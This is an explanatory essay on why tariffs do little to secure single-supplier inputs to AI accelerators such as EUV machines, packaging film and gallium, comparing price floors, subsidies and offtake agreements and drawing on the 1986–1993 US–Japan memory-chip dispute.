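# Why trade measures struggle to secure AI chip supply chains that depend on single suppliers

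## The parts of an AI chip that come from one supplier

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the huge number of multiplications a modern AI model needs. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) puts its share of the market above 85 percent. Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips, and those companies buy their machines, chemicals and metals from other suppliers. Chip production can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026).

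Buyers can choose between suppliers for most of these inputs, but for a handful, only one firm or one country can deliver the needed quality. Such an input is a single-supplier component. A chokepoint is a step whose controller can stop everything that depends on it. Many single-supplier components cost very little compared with the chip they go into, but nobody can make the chip without them. Since the 1980s, governments have tried tariffs, subsidies, export controls and price guarantees on inputs like these, often hoping that someone would build a second plant elsewhere. Identifying the particular suppliers helps to establish whether anyone did.

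### From the refinery to the server

China is usually the dominant supplier of the refined minerals at the start of the chain. It makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2026). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts its share at 87 percent for silicon metal and about 90 percent for rare-earth processing. Gallium is a slightly awkward example because the accelerator's own circuits sit on silicon. About 79 percent of the gallium that American firms use is in gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and gallium phosphide wafers, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Gallium probably reaches an AI server more through the parts around the processor, such as the lasers in optical links, than through the processor itself.

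Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Five firms make 90 percent of them, and two major suppliers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, are Japanese. Designers lay out the circuits with software that comes mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The chipmaker coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that records the printed pattern. The important photoresist makers, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, are also Japanese.

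Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to Sim, Smith and Kakkad's *Technological Chokepoints* (2026), ASML sells around 40 of its most advanced systems a year, at prices starting from roughly $220 million each, and Nikon and Canon have both stopped competing. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced logic, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) confirms. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 study and the share may well have changed since.

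Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make all of it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC's CoWoS process has about 90 percent of the market for advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory in one dense unit. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The finished package rests on a substrate, the layered board that connects it to the circuit board beneath. Ibiden and Shinko Electric are important makers of substrates. Substrates need an insulating film (ABF) from Ajinomoto, and large ones also need a low-expansion glass cloth (T-glass) from Nittobo. All four companies are Japanese.

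Several companies handle the later step of assembling servers, including Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Quanta, Wiwynn and Wistron, so a customer unhappy with one can go to another. Final assembly is probably also the easiest step to move between countries, so when a government announces that production has moved, it may be referring only to assembly.

### One firm, a few firms, one country

The parts that come from one supplier differ in who could cut off the supply and what it would take to replace it, though people in policy debates often treat them all as one problem.

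ASML, Ajinomoto and Nittobo are each a single firm in a friendly country. A fire or a bad investment decision at one of them could delay everyone who depends on it. A deliberate cutoff is less likely, at least for allies of the firm's home country. Sim and colleagues point out that the Netherlands depends on the United States for its security and has closely coordinated its lithography export decisions with Washington. They add that ASML has so few leading-edge customers that losing one of its main markets could, in the extreme, cause the company to fail. ASML is hard to replace mostly because of the knowledge required. A rival would have to recreate the lasers, optics, vacuum systems and precision mechanics, along with decades of tacit experience, and more money would speed that up only to a point.

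Japanese photoresist comes from several competing firms, so a chipmaker that already buys from two of them can get through an accident at one. But a single licensing rule from Tokyo would reach all the Japanese makers at once. The chipmaker could not switch to a supplier in another country the following week, because the new material must first pass qualification, a round of testing that often lasts many months. Marciniak points out that this is why a cheap chemical can hold up production.

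For gallium and rare-earth refining, the single supplier is in effect China's whole industry, backed by a government that has shown it will use export licences. Know-how is much less of an obstacle here, at least for gallium, which refiners recover as a byproduct when they turn bauxite into alumina. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, according to Akimitsu, who also cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times current gallium production. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped making primary gallium in 2013, 2015 and 2016 respectively. Akimitsu argues that cheaper Chinese material drove them out, and that no firm will build a new refinery while a dominant producer can cut its price until the newcomer fails.

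A price guarantee has a fair chance of bringing back a gallium producer, since the plants existed a little over ten years ago. It is much less clear how a price guarantee would help with EUV lithography.

### Measuring the concentration

Economists usually measure this sort of thing with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page defines it as the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of every firm in the market:

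$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Four firms with 25 percent each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The U.S. Department of Justice's example, with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, scores 2,600, slightly higher because the shares are uneven. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. Under the department's merger *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

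Akimitsu put the whole AI supply chain on this scale, as of July 2026. The last column below is 10,000 divided by the score.

| Step | Largest share | Counted by | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | firm | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | firm | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | country | 8,100 | 1.2 |
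| Gallium production | 99% (China) | country | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | firm | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises from the cloud back to the raw inputs. Competition authorities focus on AI models and cloud platforms, where concentration scores are modest. The severe cases involve foreign firms or foreign states, which merger reviews cannot reach.

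Some of these numbers are less precise than they look. The packaging score is 90 squared, because Akimitsu squares only the shares that a source reports individually. This makes little difference, since the score would rise only to 8,200 if one rival held the entire remaining 10 percent. A bigger problem is that the scale mixes firms and countries. TSMC's packaging and China's rare-earth processing both score 8,100, although TSMC is one company and China is a country. If ten equal Chinese firms shared China's 99 percent of gallium, the index counted by firm would be about 980, far below the 1,800 line, and the market would look healthy. That number would be right for a buyer worried about a factory fire, but useless to one worried about a Chinese export ban.

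The index's bigger omission is the time needed to replace a supplier. At the start of 2020 the United States got roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China and made under ten percent at home. Counted by country, that gives a concentration index of at least about 5,600, higher than the score for high-bandwidth memory. Yet, as Fishman recounts, masks were plentiful by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95s. A typical rare-earth mining project takes nine years to reach production, and even the US Treasury Secretary's more hopeful forecast was that breaking China's hold on rare earths would take two years. Market shares don't show this difference. Marciniak writes that a buyer would also need to know the cost of switching, how long qualification takes, the size of inventories and how long it takes to build a plant.

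### Chokepoints as weapons

Concentration becomes a political matter once a government decides to use it. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the standard account, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global economic networks tend to grow unevenly until most traffic runs through a few hubs. They argue that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

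Farrell and Newman's two cases are financial messaging and the internet. Through SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that some 11,000 financial institutions use to send payment instructions, the United States and its allies could both monitor other states and cut them off, so long as the allies agreed. On the internet, the United States could monitor other states but lacked the domestic institutions to cut them off. Neither case involves goods like gallium, and Farrell and Newman doubt that their argument holds for commodities with many suppliers. Extending it to chip inputs still seems reasonable, since a wafer maker that cannot avoid a particular refinery is in much the same position as a bank that cannot avoid SWIFT. One difference is that SWIFT becomes harder to leave as more banks join it, whereas buyers depend on Chinese gallium because of its price and the lack of another plant.

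Fishman, a former sanctions official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, offers a more practical test. A country or a close alliance must hold a near monopoly, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and a cutoff must hurt the target far more than it hurts the seller. Chinese rare earths pass easily. Exports of rare earths and magnets earned China about $3.4 billion in 2024, while US Geological Survey researchers estimate that a 30 percent disruption to US supplies of neodymium, a rare earth, would cost the United States 2.2 percent of GDP, or more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the imbalance would still be large.

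### What each instrument does, and to whom

A tariff is a tax on imports. The importer pays it at the border, then passes it on to customers, absorbs it, or negotiates a lower price with the foreign seller. Tariffs are meant to make domestic production worthwhile by making imports more expensive. If there is no domestic producer, the buyer pays the tax and keeps importing. Tariffs are also a weak threat, by Fishman's arithmetic, because the United States takes about 13 percent of world imports, so an exporter that lost the American market entirely could still sell to nearly 90 percent of the world economy.

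A subsidy moves part of a plant's cost from its owner to the taxpayer. This makes it cheaper to enter the market, but does not by itself guarantee that anyone will buy what the plant makes.

With export controls, a government forbids its own firms to sell listed goods abroad or requires a licence for each sale. Foreign buyers lose the supply, and the firms lose the revenue. Controls also give the target country a strong reason to build its own version, and Sim and colleagues attribute part of China's push into chipmaking to American controls. Controls meant to preserve a monopoly may therefore do more than a subsidy to create a competitor, but in the country they were meant to restrict.

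A price floor guarantees a producer at least a set price. Suppose a government promises a new refinery $500 a kilogram and the market price falls to $300. The government pays the missing $200, and the refinery stays open. Under an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to take a set amount from the plant. Akimitsu favours both for refining because they shift risk to the taxpayer or the committed buyer, which lets a company raise money for a plant even though the dominant producer might start a price war.

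A stockpile is material that a government or company buys in case supply is disrupted. It protects users until it runs out, but it does not add a new producer. Akimitsu recommends stockpiles for cobalt ore, tungsten and rare-earth processing, where new supply cannot arrive soon.

### What would count as success

These measures can look successful because a tariff raised revenue or a subsidy got a building put up, even if dependence on the single supplier hasn't changed. A more useful test is whether the measure led to a qualified second source, meaning another supplier of the same input whose product chipmakers have tested and accepted. Without one, the measure may only have changed who paid or where the finished machine was assembled.

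Announced projects do not pass this test. The U.S. Geological Survey lists new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but buyers will still depend on China until one of them delivers metal that a wafer maker accepts. A second plant that belongs to the same firm passes in part. A TSMC packaging line outside Taiwan would protect customers against an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan, but they would still depend on one company. The new supplier also has to operate at the bottleneck itself. Marciniak observes that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers rely on the same foundry, packaging line and memory supplier. A new server factory likewise adds little if it needs the same film and glass cloth as the old one.

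## Why a price change has little effect on a cheap part with no substitute

When a tariff falls on a single-supplier component that makes up only a tiny share of the buyer's costs, the buyer usually keeps buying it at the higher price.

Alfred Marshall explained much of the reason in *Principles of Economics* (1890), using plasterers as an example. Their wages are a small part of the cost of a house, so if wages rise by 50 percent, the house costs only slightly more, people buy nearly as many houses, and builders need nearly as many plasterers. Marshall was more interested in the reverse case, where a strike cuts the supply of plasterers. Builders who cannot finish their houses will bid for the few plasterers still working, up to the difference between the price of a house and the cost of everything else in it.

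Marshall gave four conditions under which an input's price can spike. Producers have no good replacement for the input, customers will pay more for the final product rather than go without, the input is a small part of total cost, and suppliers of the other inputs will accept lower prices when production slows. The insulating film in a chip package meets at least the first three. Marshall also noted that plasterers' bargaining power was limited because people could choose to have less plaster in their houses.

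### The demand formula

John Hicks turned this argument into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simple version for a producer that can buy its other inputs at unchanged prices. Rearranged slightly, it is

$$\lambda = (1-s)\sigma + s\eta$$

Here λ is the percentage by which purchases of the input fall when its price rises by 1 percent. The cost share, s, is the input's share of the final product's cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much producers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change, and it is zero if they cannot change the mix. Finally, η is the percentage by which sales of the final product fall when its price rises by 1 percent.

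The first half of the formula covers producers who find ways to use less of the input. The second half covers customers who buy less of the final product because it has become more expensive. For an input with a cost share of 0.1 percent, very little room for substitution (σ = 0.05) and a final product with η = 1, the formula gives

$$\lambda = 0.999 \times 0.05 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.05095$$

A 25 percent price rise therefore cuts purchases by about 1.3 percent, almost entirely because producers use less of the part in each unit they make. If they could not use less per unit, purchases would fall by 0.025 percent. An input that was just as hard to replace but made up 30 percent of costs would lose about 8 percent of its sales, because the final price would rise enough for customers to notice.

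Chirinko and Mallick correct Hicks's assumption that the cost share is constant. When σ is below one, the share grows as the input becomes more expensive. The correction hardly matters for a 25 percent tariff, which raises the share only from 0.1 percent to about 0.12 percent, but it matters a great deal in a shortage, when the price may rise several-fold.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and manufacturers can cut their use of some materials more easily than it seems. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that makers of certain magnets would use about 43 percent less heavy rare earth per magnet if the price doubled, which implies an elasticity nearer 0.8. Manufacturers seem to replace a material entirely much less often. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, but manufacturers have not switched to aluminium, although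 analysts long expected them to do so once the ratio reached three. Magnet makers also need time to redesign a magnet, so σ is probably close to zero in the first weeks of a shortage and higher some years later.

The formula only covers how much of the input producers use in total. A tariff is also supposed to move orders from a foreign maker to a domestic one, and buyers might respond strongly to the price difference if a domestic maker existed. Without a second source, they have nowhere to move their orders, so the tariff can only shift orders if it leads somebody to build a plant.

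### An accelerator with $30 of film

Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and contains $30 of film (both figures are invented for illustration). A 25 percent tariff on the film would add $7.50 to the cost of the accelerator, or 0.025 percent of its price. An increase that small is unlikely to make any customer cancel an order.

Suppose also that the world buys $600 million of film a year, all of it for accelerators. That is enough for 20 million accelerators, worth $600 billion. A newcomer that won 20 percent of the film market would sell $120 million of film a year at today's price. If the tariff let the newcomer charge 25 percent more than it otherwise could, the newcomer would gain at most $30 million a year.

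Suppose that 10 percent of the film disappears and nobody has stocks or a substitute. Two million accelerators, worth $60 billion, would go unbuilt. The missing film would have sold for $60 million, a thousandth of that. The $60 billion somewhat overstates the loss, because the unused processors and memory still exist and somebody may use them later. Even so, the film maker would earn far less from supplying the missing film than its customers would lose without it.

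### Why market value understates the damage

Hulten's theorem, from 1978, is economists' standard shortcut for estimating how much a disruption in one industry costs the whole economy. It holds that if producers in an industry become 1 percent less productive, total output falls by 1 percent times that industry's sales as a share of GDP. The theorem assumes competitive markets and a small disruption. Under those conditions, an input's price equals the value of its last unit, so losing that unit costs the economy about that price.

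If we treat the accelerator industry as a whole economy, the shortcut puts the cost of losing 10 percent of the film at about $60 million. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) explain how this kind of estimate goes wrong by comparing Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so the shortcut gives the same answer for both, although a large power cut would do more harm than closing a similar fraction of Walmart's shops.

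The theorem is only a first-order approximation, which assumes that losses grow in proportion to the size of the shock. Baqaee and Farhi account for how the effect changes as the shock grows. When producers cannot easily replace a scarce good, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so its share of spending grows. Each further unit lost then reduces output by more than the one before. They apply this to the oil shocks of the 1970s. In a later summary, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, Baqaee (2025) reports that oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, so the same shock would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Accounting for this change raised the estimated damage from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

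For the film, the simplest case in Baqaee and Farhi is the most useful, the one in which nobody can move workers into making the scarce good. With film and "everything else in the accelerator" as the two goods, output relative to normal is

$$\frac{Y}{\bar{Y}} = \left[\, sA^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-s) \,\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where A is the film supply as a fraction of normal. With s = 0.001 and $600 billion of accelerators, the formula gives these losses:

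| Film supply falls by | Easy substitution (σ = 1) | Very little (σ = 0.05) | None (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.06 billion | $0.2 billion | $60 billion |
| 30% | $0.2 billion | $20 billion | $180 billion |
| 50% | $0.4 billion | $169 billion | $300 billion |

The $60 billion figure holds only if producers cannot substitute at all. With the small flexibility assumed in the demand formula, a 10 percent shortage would cost them about $200 million. The price of film would rise roughly eightfold, to around $245 per accelerator, and engineers would find ways to waste less of it. Those savings have a limit, and once half the film is gone, the loss is well over half of what it would be with a fixed recipe. With no substitution (σ = 0), Baqaee and Farhi call the first-order estimate "completely uninformative", even for small shocks.

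The danger from a cheap input depends heavily on how much of the supply is lost and how quickly. A buyer that relies on one supplier with one plant is more likely to lose everything at once than a buyer with several suppliers, which might well lose 10 percent.

Baqaee and Farhi also solve the opposite case, in which workers can move freely between industries. In that case, a 10 percent fall in the film makers' productivity would cost only about $67 million, even with σ = 0, because workers would shift into making film until the shortage ended. Most of the damage therefore occurs because nobody else can start making the input in time.

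### Evidence from natural disasters

The argument so far is theoretical, and a company could in principle protect itself by stockpiling parts or keeping a reserve supplier. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) tested whether American companies manage to do this. Listed firms in the United States must report any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, which let Barrot and Sauvagnat match suppliers with customers. They then examined how the customers' sales changed after a major natural disaster struck the county where a supplier had its headquarters.

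Customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, against an average of about 10 percent, and their share prices fell by about 1 percent. The suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' cost of goods sold, so the fall in sales growth was large for such small purchases. Sales did not rise above their normal path afterwards, which suggests that the customers had lost the orders for good.

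Barrot and Sauvagnat then separated hard-to-replace suppliers from the rest in three ways. The first was by whether the supplier's industry made differentiated or standard goods. A disaster at a differentiated-goods supplier cut customers' sales growth by four to five percentage points, while one at a standard-goods supplier had almost no effect. The gap was smaller when they sorted suppliers by research spending or number of patents. Customers' sales growth then fell by three to four points if the supplier was hard to replace and by one to two points if it was not, though most of the smaller falls were not statistically significant. The disasters had not hit the hard-to-replace suppliers any harder, so the difference seems to come from customers' inability to switch.

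Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2025) repeated the exercise with 52 American disasters between 1978 and 2017 and again found a fall of about three points. Their earlier paper, *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks* (2022), reported that the effect was weaker for companies that bought from many suppliers or many places. This is some of the more direct evidence that a second source is worth having.

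Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that each dollar of sales lost at a supplier led to $2.40 of lost sales at its customers, far less than the thousand dollars in the film example. Storms and floods usually disrupt a supplier for a few quarters at most, and few of these suppliers can have been the only source for an entire industry. The study supports the direction of the argument, but it doesn't show how bad the loss of a sole supplier would be.

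### What a tariff leaves in place

A second film maker ought to be a valuable business because an interruption would cost so much. But it would face several obstacles, and a tariff removes few of them.

Qualification is a bigger obstacle for a cheap part than for an expensive one. Suppose the newcomer's film ruins one extra accelerator in every thousand. The expected loss is $30 per accelerator, as much as the film costs, so the chipmaker would gain nothing from switching even if the new film were free. Avoiding the $7.50 tariff on the old film would make up for only one extra failure in every 4,000. A chipmaker will want a lot of test data before it takes that risk, and a tariff doesn't shorten the testing.

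The newcomer also has to learn how to make the product. Akimitsu points to learning by doing, the tendency of unit costs to fall as a producer's total past output grows. An incumbent has had decades to lower its costs this way. If a new plant's costs are 40 percent higher in its early years, a 25 percent tariff still leaves its product more expensive than the imports, and without orders the plant can't build up the output that would lower its costs.

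The size of the market also discourages new suppliers. Baqaee notes that firms need a minimum size to be viable, so capacity grows in large steps. If the smallest efficient film plant could supply 40 percent of the world's demand, a newcomer with 20 percent of the market would use only half its capacity. Running the plant full would be no better, because demand hardly responds to price. With λ at about 0.05, the price would have to fall by roughly 85 percent before buyers took an extra 10 percent of film. The incumbent would presumably cut its own output before the price fell that far, but the newcomer cannot count on it. Rapid growth in AI chips eases the problem, since a new plant can fill new orders instead of displacing old ones. Gallium capacity is also easier to add. Akimitsu finds that a refiner only needs to add a recovery circuit to an operating alumina plant.

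The biggest deterrent to a new supplier may be that the incumbent can cut its price once the new plant is built. Suppose the newcomer spends $200 million on a plant that sells $120 million of film a year and costs $80 million a year to run. The $40 million left over each year would repay the investment in five years. If the incumbent then cuts its price by a third and the newcomer has to match it, the newcomer's sales fall to $80 million a year, which only covers the running costs. The newcomer cannot recover its $200 million, and a lender who foresees this will not finance the plant.

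Such a price cut would also hurt the incumbent. With the other 80 percent of the market, it would give up $160 million a year to fight off a rival with sales of $120 million. A private company might accept the competition, or offer discounts only to customers testing the newcomer's film. A government that values its hold over buyers could cover the losses for years, so the threat is more believable from Chinese refiners than from a listed Japanese company. Prices can also collapse without anyone planning it. The American rare-earth miner Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015 after such a collapse.

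Finally, an American tariff on packaging film would miss most of the film, because Asian factories build it into substrates and chip packages, and it reaches the United States inside finished chips or servers. A tariff on finished chips, like the American one of 2026, does tax the film inside them, but at the same rate regardless of who made the film, so it gives a new film maker no advantage over the old one.

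Protection can still build an industry. Akimitsu cites research on the Napoleonic blockade, which cut France off from British goods and left it with a larger mechanised industry long afterwards. But France had a big home market for the protected goods, and its customers did not have to spend months testing each new supplier's product.

### How each measure changes the newcomer's sums

The table compares the alternatives using the same invented plant. The last two columns show how much money the newcomer has left each year after running costs, first at today's price and then if the incumbent cuts its price by a third.

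| Measure | Newcomer pays for plant | Left over at today's price | Left over after price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $40 million | $0 |
| 25% tariff, film used in Asia | $200 million | $40 million | $0 |
| 25% tariff, all film used in the US | $200 million | $70 million | $20 million |
| Subsidy for half the plant | $100 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Price floor at today's price | $200 million | $40 million | $40 million |
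| Offtake agreement at today's price | $200 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The tariff has no effect while the film goes to Asia. If American factories used the film, the tariff would help somewhat, because it would raise the incumbent's price even during a price war. The newcomer would still need ten years to recover its investment at $20 million a year.

A subsidy reduces how much the investor could lose, so it might attract a company that thinks a price war is unlikely. But a company that expects one will still not invest, because half of $200 million is a lot to spend on a plant that earns nothing.

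The price floor deals with the price war directly. The government would pay the newcomer $40 million a year while the low price lasted, and nothing if the incumbent did not cut its price. The incumbent also has less reason to start a price war against a rival it cannot drive out, so a believable guarantee may cost very little. The risk for taxpayers is that the newcomer's costs never come down and the government keeps supporting it indefinitely.

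A price floor normally tops up the price only of film that somebody has bought, so it doesn't help if no chipmaker qualifies the film. An offtake agreement provides a committed buyer, which then has a reason to put its own engineers on the testing. But an agreement that fixes the quantity and follows the market price leaves the newcomer exposed to a price war, and one that lapses if the film fails its tests leaves it with the qualification risk. A newcomer facing both problems would want a price floor and a committed buyer together, for long enough to bring its costs down.

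### The case that a second source is cheap

A good reply to much of this pessimism is that the market is small enough for somebody to pay for a second source. In the example, a government could build the entire plant for $200 million. If the incumbent then stopped production completely, the new plant could keep 20 percent of accelerator output going, worth $120 billion a year. A price war would add $40 million a year to the cost of the floor, or $2 for each of the 20 million accelerators. On these numbers a second source is affordable, and the more likely problem is that nobody with the money has paid attention or been willing to commit for long enough.

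Companies' incentives make this plausible. A purchasing manager who negotiates 1 percent off a $30,000 accelerator saves $300, while getting the film for free would save only $30. If a company did pay for a second source, its competitors could also buy from the new plant. Baqaee's research on Belgian manufacturers suggests that when new suppliers equal to 1 percent of the total appeared, their customers' unit costs fell by around 0.3 percent. The new supplier does not collect that gain itself, which is a reasonable argument for a subsidy or a joint agreement among buyers.

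Governments similarly struggle to make lasting commitments. An investor deciding whether to build a plant needs to believe that a price guarantee will last through ten years of budgets and several elections, even when film is plentiful and the payments look wasteful.

The reply is convincing for film and probably for gallium, because the sums are small and a competent chemical or metals company could plausibly learn the process. Even then, spending more would not remove the wait for qualification, so work has to start well before a shortage. The reply is much weaker for EUV lithography, where a rival would need far more than $200 million and would still lack ASML's experience.

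## American tariffs and price floors on Japanese memory chips and screens, 1986 to 1993

In 1986 the United States set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, and in 1991 it put a 63 percent duty on a type of computer screen that no American factory made in volume. The screen duty is the closest early test of a tariff on a part with no domestic supplier. In 1993 an explosion in Japan stopped more than half the world's output of a cheap chip material, and chipmakers coped with little help from trade policy.

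### Minimum prices for memory chips

The 1986 dispute was mostly about DRAMs, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAM does the same job as another's, so buyers choose largely on price. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the market fell from 70 to 20 percent and the Japanese share rose from under 30 to about 75 percent, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996). Demand collapsed in 1985. Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only American companies still making DRAMs for sale, though IBM and AT&T kept making them for their own use. The trade publication Tech Monitor put losses in 1985 and 1986 at $2 billion for American memory makers and a reported $4 billion for Japanese ones.

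American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad for less than the home price or less than cost plus a normal profit. The Commerce Department preliminarily found that a fair price for the newer DRAMs would be about 40 percent higher. That did not prove that the Japanese firms were selling at a loss. Irwin (1996) explains in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that, in a parallel case on an older chip, the department took the profit of the only company whose figures it could verify, which was above the legal minimum of 8 percent, and added it to the other companies' estimated costs.

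To avoid anti-dumping duties, Japan signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement in 1986. Every quarter, the Commerce Department would use each Japanese company's costs to calculate the lowest price at which that company could sell in the United States. Japan would stop exports below that price and "monitor" prices in other countries. In a secret letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign chipmakers would increase their share of the Japanese market from 8.5 percent to slightly more than 20 percent within five years. The US government treated the letter as a promise, but the Japanese government denied that it was one.

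Chip buyers, rather than the government, paid for the price floor, and the money went to whoever made the chips. Japanese firms made about 90 percent of them, according to *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994), so most of the money went to the companies that the agreement was supposed to restrain.

The Commerce Department based the first minimum prices on old production data. Chip costs fall quickly as a factory gains experience, so the prices were too high, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. The department lowered the minimums the next quarter. Chips were still much cheaper in Asia, and Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border by car. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so with a price gap of $2, a single trip could be worth more than $40,000.

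Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to make companies raise their prices, so it pressed them to produce less, and in February 1987 it asked for a 10 percent cut. The American industry association complained about "artificial shortages", although Japan had no obvious other way to push prices up.

In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $165 million to slow progress on the market-share target and $135 million to cheap chip sales in other countries. They did not tax the chips themselves and, except for laptops, chose products that Americans could easily buy from other suppliers. Japanese chipmakers then followed MITI's instructions more closely, and Washington lifted the $135 million portion by November. The tariffs seem to have worked as a threat, but they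 did so by taxing goods that had plenty of other suppliers.

### Who gained from expensive chips

The price of a 256K DRAM rose 59 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although DRAMs normally get cheaper every year. Irwin thinks the main causes were a boom in computer sales and the Japanese production cuts, which by then had also held back investment in new capacity.

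The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off, but their price did not jump. Several American companies, including Intel, had never stopped making EPROMs, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of that market. This fits the idea that restricting a dominant supplier is expensive when buyers have few alternatives, although demand for the two kinds of chip may have grown at different rates, which could also have affected their prices.

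Market analysts estimated that Japanese firms made $1.2 billion in profit in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone. The two remaining American sellers also did well. DRAMs supplied as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits that year, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Irwin cites a rough estimate by the economists Hufbauer and Elliott that chip buyers lost $1.2 billion from the agreement, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million, more than three times as much. By the same estimate, the agreement added about 2,300 American chip jobs, so buyers paid roughly $520,000 in higher prices for each job. Another rough calculation suggests that computer manufacturing lost one job for each job kept in DRAM production.

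None of the American companies that had left the DRAM market came back. Motorola bought unfinished chips from Toshiba and assembled them in Malaysia, which let it avoid the minimum prices.

U.S. Memories, a consortium that IBM, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and others backed in 1989, came closest to becoming a new American producer. Its members promised to buy some of its output, much as in an offtake agreement. A company that owned 10 percent had to buy 5 percent of the chips, so even a fully funded plant would have had committed buyers for only half its output. Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to future purchases, and the consortium collapsed in January 1990. By then, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 report to Congress, *The Domestic Flat Panel Display Industry*, new Korean factories had created a glut of memory chips. Computer makers had wanted a domestic supplier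 while chips were scarce, but they lost interest when prices fell.

The agreement did not cover the Korean companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, so they could sell at the higher prices without any limit on their output. Irwin finds that this sped up their entry, but he does not estimate by how much. By the early 1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Computer makers now had a second source, probably partly because of the agreement, though nobody in Washington had planned it. Because DRAMs were standard products, Samsung could win customers more easily than a new maker of packaging film could today.

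Micron responded in 1992 by filing a dumping complaint against the Korean firms. The Commerce Department first calculated a duty of 87 percent for Samsung, then cut it to 0.74 percent after the company supplied its own cost figures.

### The argument over the American recovery

American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. The Clinton administration and some members of Congress credited the agreement with helping save the industry. Johnson (1996), in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, replied that it had "nearly destroyed America's computer industry". That seems exaggerated, since the Office of Technology Assessment found many American computer makers competitive in 1995.

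Defenders of the agreement can point to its market-share target. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, and even Irwin, a critic, thinks MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers was probably part of the reason. The target called for customers to buy from different suppliers, which the minimum prices did not do. It could only work because those suppliers already had chips to sell.

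The agreement is harder to connect with the wider recovery. American firms' share of DRAM production stayed at roughly 20 percent from the late 1980s, while their growth came from microprocessors and custom chips, which the minimum prices did not cover. Irwin concludes that the agreement had little to do with the recovery. Baldwin argues that the minimum prices harmed American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because they did not apply inside Japan. Japanese computer makers could therefore buy memory more cheaply than their American competitors.

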